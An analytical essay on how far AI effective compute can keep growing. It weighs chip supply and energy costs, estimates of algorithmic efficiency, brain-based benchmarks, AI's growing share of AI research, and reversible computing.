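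Long construction times have led to shortages instead. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, though chips usually get cheaper to rent as they age. Wei described the gap between supply and demand as large and said a lack of packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. TSMC can't close the gap quickly. A 3 nm chip factory it announced in October 2026 will start production in 2028, and it now takes five to seven years to develop a new node, build the capacity and reach high volume.

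Nesov predicts a slowdown after 2028, so it's too early to judge his forecast. His premise still looks right, and Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The two companies can grow faster than the industry for a few years by using a larger share of its chips. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. From then on, continuing to quadruple would require world investment in AI to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks investment could grow that fast from $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

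A slowdown around 2030 is therefore likely, but it would not stop progress, because even a constant budget buys new chips every year, and each dollar buys more computing than the year before.

### What happens if chips stop improving

Splitting Infinity predicts that chips will stop improving in perhaps 30 years and argues that computing would then become very cheap. Almost any country can already acquire chip technology that is about ten years old, because the trade secrets have spread and the equipment is for sale. If the best chips stopped changing, everyone else would catch up in about a decade, and competition would drive down profit margins. Owners would also have no reason to replace working hardware, so they could use it for decades.

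The argument is plausible, and prices for older nodes offer some support. TrendForce reported in 2025 that TSMC was considering cutting them while raising prices for its newest nodes. But the ten-year rule might not hold for the most advanced chips. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and China still can't match the leading factories. Chips that run hot for decades also wear out. And if owners kept chips for 25 years instead of five, chipmakers would sell a fifth as many replacements, which would leave less money for research and help make the end of progress permanent.

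An H100 shows how far prices could fall. It costs about $30,000 and draws 700 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it continuously for five years costs

0.7 kW × 43,800 hours × $0.10 ≈ $3,000

so electricity makes up about a tenth of the total. The table shows how the annual cost changes if owners keep the chip longer and then if its price falls by nine tenths. It ignores interest and repairs.

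| Case | Hardware per year | Electricity per year | Total | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 chip, kept 5 years | $6,000 | $610 | $6,610 | 9% |
| $30,000 chip, kept 25 years | $1,200 | $610 | $1,810 | 34% |
| $3,000 chip, kept 25 years | $120 | $610 | $730 | 84% |
| Free chip | $0 | $610 | $610 | 100% |

Even a free chip would cost $610 a year to run, so the total can fall at most 11-fold. In a whole data center, only about 40% of the power reaches the chips, so each H100 accounts for about $7,700 of electricity over five years. One estimate in the discussion of Nesov's essay puts the cost of the chip with its server, networking and share of the building at $49,000. If all of that became free, the annual cost would fall only about sevenfold.

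Cheaper hardware would therefore bring a large but one-time gain, equal to six or seven years of price-performance growth at today's rate. After that, computing could get cheaper only if electricity did or if chips performed more operations per joule. Electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would lower the price floor about threefold. Conventional chips may still have a 10- to 100-fold gain in energy efficiency left, which would lower the floor in proportion.

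### Would energy costs bring an AI winter?

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, as happened in the 1970s and late 1980s. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, an essay posted on LessWrong when GPT-3 was the leading language model, predicted another. It compared the energy of a single transistor switch with the Landauer limit and found a gap of only three orders of magnitude, enough for 10 to 20 years of improvement. After that, it argued, developers could no longer rely on cheaper computing and would need better algorithms, and progress would falter if those came too slowly.

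The essay's own figures weaken the case. The essay estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $5 million at market prices, including $350,000 (7%) for energy. A tenfold rise in electricity prices would have made the run about 60% more expensive, which is far from prohibitive.

It also underestimated how much developers would spend. The essay described a training run 1,000 times as large as GPT-3's on a computer at the Landauer limit, and said that going further would require new algorithms or an effort like the Manhattan Project. By Nesov's estimate, developers reached about that scale in 2024 with ordinary H100s. They got there mostly by buying more and better chips, long before energy efficiency reached any limit.

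The essay is right that energy will matter more once hardware is cheap and stops improving. But reaching the efficiency limit would only stop the energy used per operation from falling. Existing AI systems would cost no more to run, and those that earned enough to cover their electricity would still do so. Progress would slow, which is all the essay means by a winter. A collapse in funding is more likely to start with disappointing revenue, because companies have to recover the cost of hardware they have already bought, which is about ten times what they pay for electricity.

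## How far could AI improve on chips that no longer do?

If chips stopped improving, developers could still look for software that gets more out of each operation. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet set a record for recognizing objects in photographs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019, developers could train a network to the same accuracy with 1/44 of the operations. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over those seven years.

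### How researchers measure better software

Researchers choose a result, such as a test score, and count the operations that an older and a newer method need to reach it. If the newer method needs 1/44 as many, the gain is 44-fold. This measure leaves out progress that makes a result possible for the first time. A method from 1990 might not have matched AlexNet with any realistic amount of computing, so the gain over it would be enormous. The 44-fold figure may therefore greatly understate progress in image recognition.

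Researchers estimate the gain for language models in two ways. Some draw a line through the models that reached a given score with the least computing at each date. Others fit a statistical model of how ability depends on computing and time. Both methods lack data, because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used and tests become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an example of how such estimates can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million.

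The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Most newer estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a sixfold gain, and Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to match each level of ability that an earlier model had reached. Matching a level is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a new model on an older one's answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay fixed.

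| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Language models, 2012–2023, first stage of training | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Recent language models, mostly the first stage | 6× | 2–50× |
| All stages of training, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| Catching up with a known ability | 60× | – |
| Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6× | – |

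The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, and hardly any public data exist on how much computing they take. A gain of several-fold a year is plausible because different methods give estimates in that range, but nobody can defend a more exact number.

### Training, running and thinking for longer

Software can also make a finished model cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of software, it looked only at open models, which many companies can offer at competitive prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. Larger figures usually don't separate software from other causes. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites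 a 280-fold fall in two years in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on one test, and Epoch AI reports falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of ability. If chips stopped improving, only the part of these falls due to software would continue.

A third way to improve results is to use more computing on each answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models would have done with about ten times the pretraining. But a developer pays for training once and for the extra reasoning every time someone asks a question. Much of the gain therefore comes from moving the cost from training to use, which is worthwhile for a hard research problem but not for millions of simple requests.

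### The objection that the gains came from scale

All these estimates assume that software gains accumulate over time, regardless of how much computing is used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, challenged this assumption with experiments. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models since 2017, and replaced its modern components with older ones to measure how much more computing it then needed. Most of the modern components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the leading earlier design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

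That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. When they required only modest accuracy in predicting text, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer. At a stricter standard it needed 29 times as much. The trend among notable models had reached about 10^22 operations per training run by 2023, though the leading models used far more. Extended to 10^22 operations, the results of Gundlach and colleagues give

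352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

They report 3,360. The first two factors, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain in orders of magnitude.

By their figures, the advantage over an LSTM grew 63% a year while computing grew 4.1-fold a year. This implies that the gain rises roughly as

C^(ln 1.63 / ln 4.1) ≈ C^0.35

so ten times the computing makes the same invention 2.2 times as valuable. Anyone who compared each year's models with an LSTM would have seen steady software progress, even if nobody had invented anything after the Transformer. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models shows a constant twofold advantage and no growth at all. If training runs stopped growing, the progress measured against the LSTM would stop too.

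*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compared models from many developers and attributed most progress at the frontier to computing, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry contributed a 7.5-fold gain. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same ability, which suggests that many could still improve a good deal without more chips.

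#### How strong the objection is

The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of computing, so a slightly different slope would greatly change the 352 figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for gains that grow with scale, and its statistical fits suggested they were negligible. But controlled experiments are better evidence than fits to scattered public data, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that methods whose gains grow with scale have been very important.

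Better training data are the most promising reply. Epoch AI thinks they may account for most software progress, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test them. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text, choose the mix and add material written by other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with about the same training computation, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year at a fixed scale. This may overstate the gain, because if gpt-oss-20b learned from text written by a larger model, the comparison leaves out the larger model's computation.

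Developers may also have favored methods that work best at large scale because they expected scale to keep growing. With fixed computing budgets, they would have had more reason to look for other methods, though nobody knows how many they would have found. The objection is also weaker if chips stop improving but total computing power does not stop growing. If the number of chips keeps increasing, gains that depend on scale will continue, but more slowly.

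### Can more research make up for less computing?

Finding new methods takes computing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail at large scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that a developer wants to be sure of the method before paying for a long run.

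Economists ask how well more researchers could replace missing experiments. They summarize the answer in one number, the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard formula, with equal weights for researchers L and experimental computing E,

research output = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose computing stays fixed and the number of researchers rises 100-fold. At σ = 2, output rises 30-fold. At σ = 0.61, a value from economic models of automation, it rises 2.7-fold, and even an infinite number of researchers could not triple it. At σ = 0 it doesn't rise at all, because every idea needs its own experiment. Fixed computing would eventually cap research if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

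The evidence doesn't settle this. One attempt to measure σ used AI companies' responses to changes in the relative prices of computing and researchers. If the two are easy to swap, a company should spend a larger share of its budget on whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes estimates that range from no substitution to easy substitution.

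More recent evidence shows that choosing experiments well can stretch a fixed supply of chips. *TasteVal* (2026) gave AI systems and human experts research tasks with 40 hours of chip time each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with that time as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4 was only 0.03 times as efficient. But 40 hours on one chip is a tiny experiment, and the difficulty Paino describes appears only in large ones.

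Developers could still do a lot of testing with a fixed supply of chips. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. Research could probably continue this way for decades, as long as developers can recognize useful ideas at scales they can already reach.

### The brain as a benchmark

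A human brain shows that some learning method needs far less computing than today's AI, provided we can estimate how much the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one Carlsmith relies on most starts from the brain's mechanisms. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is

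(10^13 to 10^15 signals per second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are necessary. One of two other methods used as checks scales up from artificial systems that do the work of a known part of the brain, such as the retina. The other divides the brain's power use by the Landauer limit to get an upper bound.

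The central estimate roughly matches what one H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. This doesn't mean that an H100 could run a mind, because a brain-sized program would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, and someone would have to write or train it. Carlsmith calls the estimates back-of-the-envelope calculations, and neuroscientists have no consensus on them.

Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so a human upbringing takes about

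10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

or between 10^22 and 10^26 across Carlsmith's main range. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2026 at about 10^27. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculates that Anthropic used roughly that much for Claude Mythos, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10^27. The gap is therefore about three orders of magnitude, but could be anywhere from one to five.

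One objection is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. That matters more for how hard a brain-like method would be to find than for what it would cost to use, since developers could copy it for free once they had it. A fairer objection is that models and people have learned different things. A leading model has learned far more facts than any person but can still fail at tasks people find easy.

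### The case for nine to fifteen orders of magnitude

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden argue in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that software could go well beyond the brain. Forethought's estimate that software could add about 12 orders of magnitude draws on their work. It has two parts:

- **Catching up with the brain: 5 orders of magnitude.** Forethought assumed that a future model, which it called GPT-6, would take 10^29 operations to train. If each were as useful as an operation in the brain, the model would need 10^5 times as many as a person.
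- **Going beyond the brain: another 4 to 10.** People see little data for the size of their brains, spend only a small part of their lives on focused study and often learn from poor material. Evolution also had to build brains from living cells, by blind search, and people can share what they know only through language.

The total is 9 to 15, with 12 as the midpoint.

The first part is too large for today's models. Starting from 10^27 operations reduces it to 3 and the total to 7 to 13. The first part also assumes that the training run produces something about as capable as a person. The room for improvement is larger if today's methods would need far more than 10^27 operations to match people at everything, and smaller if they would need less.

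The reasons for going beyond the brain are sensible but hard to quantify. If people spend a twentieth of their lives on focused study, cutting out everything else would save at most a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The real saving would be smaller, because the rest of life teaches them to see, move, talk and deal with other people. Rebalancing the size of a model against its training data is one of the few changes of this kind that anyone has quantified. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3.7-fold in 2023, though the brain may be much further from the best balance. Differences between people with similar brains suggest that the brain's methods can be improved, but they don't show by how many orders of magnitude.

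Davidson said in the discussion of the paper that the figures for this part came from asking various people which improvements might be possible and guessing their size, and called the limits "especially speculative". Davidson also agreed with critics that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's simulations allowed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* notes that the researchers Erdil and Barnett doubt that a burst of progress from software alone would last for more than one order of magnitude.

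A gain of twelve orders of magnitude would reduce 10^29 operations to 10^17, which an H100 could perform in under two minutes. Training usually takes about six operations per adjustable number for each word fragment in the data, so a modest model with a billion adjustable numbers could see about 17 million fragments, the contents of a hundred or so books. Learning as much as a person from a hundred well-chosen books sounds extraordinary but not absurd. A gain of fifteen orders of magnitude would leave only 17,000 fragments, about as much as a long magazine article, and nobody could learn a person's range of skills from that. A developer could use the gain to make a more capable model instead of reducing the computation for training, but the top of the range still looks doubtful as a measure of learning efficiency.

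The brain is evidence that AI could improve by about three orders of magnitude on chips that no longer improve. A few more orders of magnitude seem likely, because there is no particular reason evolution would have arrived at the best method. The rest, up to a total of 12, are a guess, and none of these figures estimate how long the improvements would take to find.

### Frozen chips, but more of them

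Suppose chips stay as they are today while factories keep making them. Developers would then change how they train. A developer with a fixed launch date can start early and train for longer, or wait for a larger budget and better chips and software. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses a simple model of this choice. If everything the developer is waiting for grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length T yields an amount proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest at T = 1/g. Training budgets now grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With a threefold software gain,

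T = 1 / ln(3.5 × 1.49 × 3) ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months

If the number of chips grew by only 5% a year and software improved 1.6-fold, the best length for a training run would be almost two years. Longer runs would give developers a one-time gain of about fivefold, but products would improve less often.

If each operation kept using the same energy, the Earth could support about 5% annual growth in the number of chips, at most, for two centuries. That would multiply the number of chips about 17,000-fold. If the rule C^0.35 held that far, which is a very long extrapolation, the larger scale would increase the efficiency advantage of today's methods over an LSTM by another factor of 30, but it might add no efficiency compared with today's Transformers.

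New methods would depend on how much research people do. Tadepalli pools four estimates, focusing mostly on the cost of running models, and estimates that efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year. So efficiency has doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of cumulative research, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

This means that software progress, too, has relied on growing inputs. When research grows 2.4-fold a year, everything done so far equals only about 1.2 years of work at the present rate. If the effort then stayed constant, ten years would multiply the total by about 10 and efficiency by about 11. After 200 years the total would be about 170 times today's, and efficiency would have risen

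170^1.07 ≈ 250-fold

or between 10-fold and 400,000-fold across Tadepalli's interval. Nearly half of the gain, in orders of magnitude, would come in the first decade. Going much further would take a growing research effort, which AI systems might supply.

Users would probably notice falling costs more than new abilities. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it lets smaller models do what only the largest could do before. A hospital or a school could run today's best systems on a few old chips long before anyone built a system as far ahead of today's best as today's best are ahead of GPT-3. The leading systems would still improve, but each step would take more chips or a new idea. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* uses a scaling rule in which the part of a model's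 prediction error that training can remove is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.063. Under that rule, halving this error takes about 60,000 times as much effective compute, and a trillionfold increase would cut it to about a sixth.

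## How much growth is left in total, and when would it run out?

Effective compute grows through better software, better chips and more chips. These gains multiply, so the total room for growth is the sum of the orders of magnitude left in each. Forethought estimated this total in March 2025, in what it describes as a rough research note, and warns that it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It considered only physical limits, leaving out regulation and other human constraints.

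| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12, possibly more | Learning as efficiently as the brain, then going beyond it |
| Better conventional chips | 2 | The estimated 200-fold gain left in energy efficiency |
| Better chips of any kind that erases bits | 6 (including the 2 above) | The Landauer limit |
| More chips on Earth | 5 | A larger share of the world's electricity, and far more solar power |
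| More chips in space | another 9 | Capturing the sun's entire output |

With conventional chips on Earth, the total growth left is 12 + 2 + 5 = 19 orders of magnitude. With a new paradigm that came close to the Landauer limit, it would be 12 + 6 + 5 = 23.

### Updating the budget for 2026

The figure for more chips on Earth is the product of two guesses. Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow 100-fold, to 10 to 30%. It also assumed that solar power could give the economy about 3,000 times as much energy. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounded down to 5.

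AI already uses more electricity than that. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts its share at around 0.5% in 2025. A share of 10 to 30% would be only 20 to 60 times larger. With 35 as the middle value,

35 × 3,000 ≈ 10^5

so the update uses up only the half order that Forethought had rounded away. More will go soon. In the IEA scenario that Ritchie cites, data centers use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and AI accounts for about half of that, three times its share in 2025. Waste heat is a tighter limit, and keeping AI's contribution to global warming below 1 °C would reduce the 5 orders to about 4.5.

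The starting point for chips has hardly changed, but both chip figures are generous. Two orders of magnitude is the top of the likely range for conventional chips, and the figure of 6 assumes that each operation erases very few bits.

Starting from the 2026 training runs lowers the middle of the software range from 12 to 10. Changing the software or production figures shifts both totals (19 and 23) equally, so the difference between them stays at 4.

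### What a new paradigm would add

Software and production account for 17 of the 19 orders of magnitude of growth available to conventional chips. A new paradigm would add 4 more, or 10,000 times as much computing from the same electricity. Any company that achieved this would transform the industry, but the gain would still be a fairly small part of the total. Moving conventional chips into space and powering them with the sun's whole output would add 9, for a total of 28.

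Under the scaling rule from the previous section, 19 orders of magnitude would cut a model's reducible prediction error, the part that training can remove, to roughly 1/16, and 23 would cut it to roughly 1/28. But prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do, and nobody has tested the rule over anything like this range.

The comparison depends heavily on the software estimate, most of which is guesswork. The table shows what happens if software has only 4 orders of magnitude left, enough to match the brain and go one order beyond it. The percentages are the annual growth rates that would use up each total in 200 years.

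| Budget | Conventional chips | Chips near the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software at 12, on Earth | 19 orders (24% a year) | 23 orders (30% a year) |
| Software at 4, on Earth | 11 orders (14% a year) | 15 orders (19% a year) |
| Software at 12, with the whole sun | 28 orders (38% a year) | 32 orders (45% a year) |

A new paradigm would extend the conventional total by more than a third with software at 4, compared with about a fifth with software at 12. The case for replacing conventional chips is therefore stronger if AI software is closer to its limits than Forethought thinks, though better software and more chips would still account for most of the growth.

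Adding the orders of magnitude also assumes the sources of growth are independent. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest they aren't, because the most valuable software improvements of the past decade saved more computing at larger scales. If power or money limited the number of chips, software would probably also fall short of its 12 orders.

### When the room would run out

Growth of 24% a year would double effective compute about every three years, but recent growth has been far faster. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute for AI training has risen about tenfold (one order of magnitude) a year. At that rate, conventional chips would reach their limit in 19 years, around 2045. A new paradigm would postpone this by only four years.

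Tenfold growth won't last that long, because it relies on rapidly growing budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that pace, Anthropic's computing bill would exceed the output of the world economy within six years.

Looking at each source of growth separately is more realistic. The table uses a threefold annual gain in software, the 40% trend in chips' energy efficiency, and the 50% rise in electricity use at AI-focused data centers in 2025.

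| Source of growth | Orders left | Recent growth per year | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 3-fold | 25 |
| Software, low estimate | 4 | 3-fold | 8 |
| Conventional chips | 2 | 40% | 14 |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | 6 | 40% | 41 |
| Electricity for AI on Earth | 5 | 50% | 28 |

At these rates, conventional chips would stop improving around 2040, and software and electricity would reach their limits in the early to mid-2050s. A new paradigm would keep efficiency rising until the late 2060s, and would help most at the end, when the other sources of growth were nearly exhausted.

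Growth would probably fade rather than stop suddenly. Suppose it starts at tenfold a year and slows in proportion to the orders of magnitude that remain. After 50 years, AI developers would have used 17.6 of the 19 orders, and effective compute would be growing 18% a year. After a century the rate would be 1.2% a year, or 3% if the total were 23 orders. This is only an illustration, but with a budget of about this size, growth that starts at today's pace must be slow for most of the two centuries.

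### How much AI research AI already does

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind these growth rates. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that its model, Claude, carries out. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

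IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, messages and documents for July and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how people and AI shared each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic's models graded their own contribution, which is an obvious weakness, but a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is too large to dismiss as a grading error.

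A large share of the work need not mean much faster progress. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

AI also speeds up work that people still lead, so the real effect could be larger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated this for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

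The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the test scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and including other companies' models lowers the main figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

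*TasteVal*, an October 2026 study, tested skill at choosing experiments separately from programming skill. On eight research problems, AI models and human experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. The best models' efficiency with chip time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If that trend continued and applied to research at leading companies, one forecasting model would give an 88% probability, up from 51%, that better research judgment alone could set off runaway progress.

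Ignoring how much chip time the models used, their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The newest models mostly reach an expert's result sooner. Their ability to go beyond it, which matters more for the long-term question, is growing more slowly. The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, which is rarely true of research on chip manufacturing.

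### AI in chip design

Splitting Infinity argues that AI probably won't revolutionize chip design. Arranging millions of circuit blocks and connecting them with short wires is an NP-hard problem, so no known method can always find the best answer in a reasonable time. Google uses an AI system to help lay out its TPUs, and the essay cites a 6.2% reduction in wire length. If wires account for about half of a chip's energy use, as in the midpoint estimates of Ho and colleagues, that saves about 3% of the energy, which is as much as chips gain in five weeks at the 40% trend.

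The argument from NP-hardness is weak because human engineers face the same problem and settle for good layouts instead of perfect ones. Splitting Infinity argues more convincingly that improvements in layout are one-time gains. Once an AI has found a nearly ideal layout, rearranging the same circuits again would add little.

Layout is only a small part of design, however, and most of the efficiency gains expected by the late 2030s must come from better design and shorter data paths. Much of this work suits AI because engineers can test designs in simulation before making the chip. AI could help conventional chips reach their maximum efficiency sooner, but better circuit design cannot change the Landauer limit.

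### Could AI do two centuries of hardware research in a few decades?

The research needed to approach the Landauer limit really could amount to two centuries of work. Suppose energy efficiency follows the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found for Moore's law, with research effort growing 6.8% a year to sustain a doubling every two years. A gain of six orders of magnitude then takes 20 doublings, or 40 years of steadily growing effort. Measured in years of work at today's level, the total is

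(e^(0.068 × 40) − 1) / 0.068 ≈ 210 years

The two orders of magnitude available to conventional chips would take only about 22 of those 210 years. If AI made chip research ten times as productive, the industry could do all 210 years' worth in 21 years and reach the limit of conventional designs in just over two years.

AI might supply that much extra research. Companies can run many copies of a capable model, and tenfold annual growth in effective compute would soon make AI researchers far more numerous and capable than any human workforce. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes how AI could speed up its own progress by improving its software, designing better chips, and eventually working with robots to build more of them.

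The physical steps are much harder to speed up. A new node still takes TSMC five to seven years to develop, and a new kind of transistor usually takes about 20. A wafer spends months in the factory, so engineers wait that long to learn whether a new process worked. Brilliant researchers could run more experiments at once and waste fewer of them, but they would still have to wait for results before designing the next round.

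Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this delay as central. It calls the time needed to go once around a feedback loop the generation time, and finds that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. If each trip around the loop makes AI ten times as capable, capability grows 100-fold a year when a trip takes six months, but 47% a year when it takes six years.

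Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* draws a similar distinction. It describes very rapid AI improvement as quite plausible once AI can do all AI research. It is less sure that brilliant AI workers could then build radically new technologies within a couple of years, because a shortage of capable workers may not be the main obstacle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems able to design their own successors don't exist yet and are not inevitable, and that developing them would require enough computing power.

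Production is likely to grow the slowest. An increase of five orders of magnitude means doubling the electricity that AI uses almost 17 times, along with the chips, solar panels and power lines. If each doubling took three years, about as long as it takes to build a very large data center or power plant, the expansion would take 50 years. Robots could shorten construction, but making them would also require new factories.

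AI is therefore likely to speed up software gains the most, perhaps exhausting them within a decade or two, and to bring chip designs to their limits earlier than human engineers would. Manufacturing and construction will probably spread the remaining growth over at least half a century, which is still much less than two centuries. Conventional chips would reach their efficiency ceiling sooner, which would increase demand for an alternative, and the same AI systems would be available to develop one.

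## Could reversible or superconducting digital circuits pass the energy limit?

Reversible and superconducting circuits compute with bits, as conventional chips do. Reversible circuits recover much of their switching energy instead of turning it all into heat. Superconducting circuits replace transistors with very cold switches that use little energy. Ordinary transistor circuits will probably stop improving at 10 to 100 times today's efficiency, and either technology might exceed that. Only circuits that avoid erasing bits could also go below the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release.

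### A gate that runs backward

An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?*, a reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs and produces a different output pattern for every input pattern.

The Fredkin gate has three inputs. The first is a control, C. When C is 0, the other two inputs pass straight through, and when C is 1 they swap places. Fixing the third input at 0 makes the gate calculate AND:

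| Inputs (C, A, 0) | Outputs | Third output = C AND A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The four output patterns all differ, and a second Fredkin gate would turn each one back into its inputs. But the first two outputs are left over. A long calculation produces many of these leftovers, and erasing them would release the heat that using these gates had avoided.

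### Bennett's method and its cost

Landauer concluded that the leftovers would fill any computer's memory and that reversible computing was a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 his younger IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a solution. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backward, which returns every leftover to its blank starting state. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker who retraces the route and removes all traces of the trip.

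Running the calculation backward doubles the time. Memory is a harder problem, because the computer must keep its intermediate results until it has retraced them. To use less memory, it can save some results as checkpoints and recalculate the rest. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) explains that in Bennett's scheme, each extra checkpoint doubles the length of calculation that fits in memory but triples the number of steps. With room for 1,024 checkpoints, a calculation of 1,024 stages takes 2,047 steps. With room for only 11, it takes 3^10, or about 59,000.

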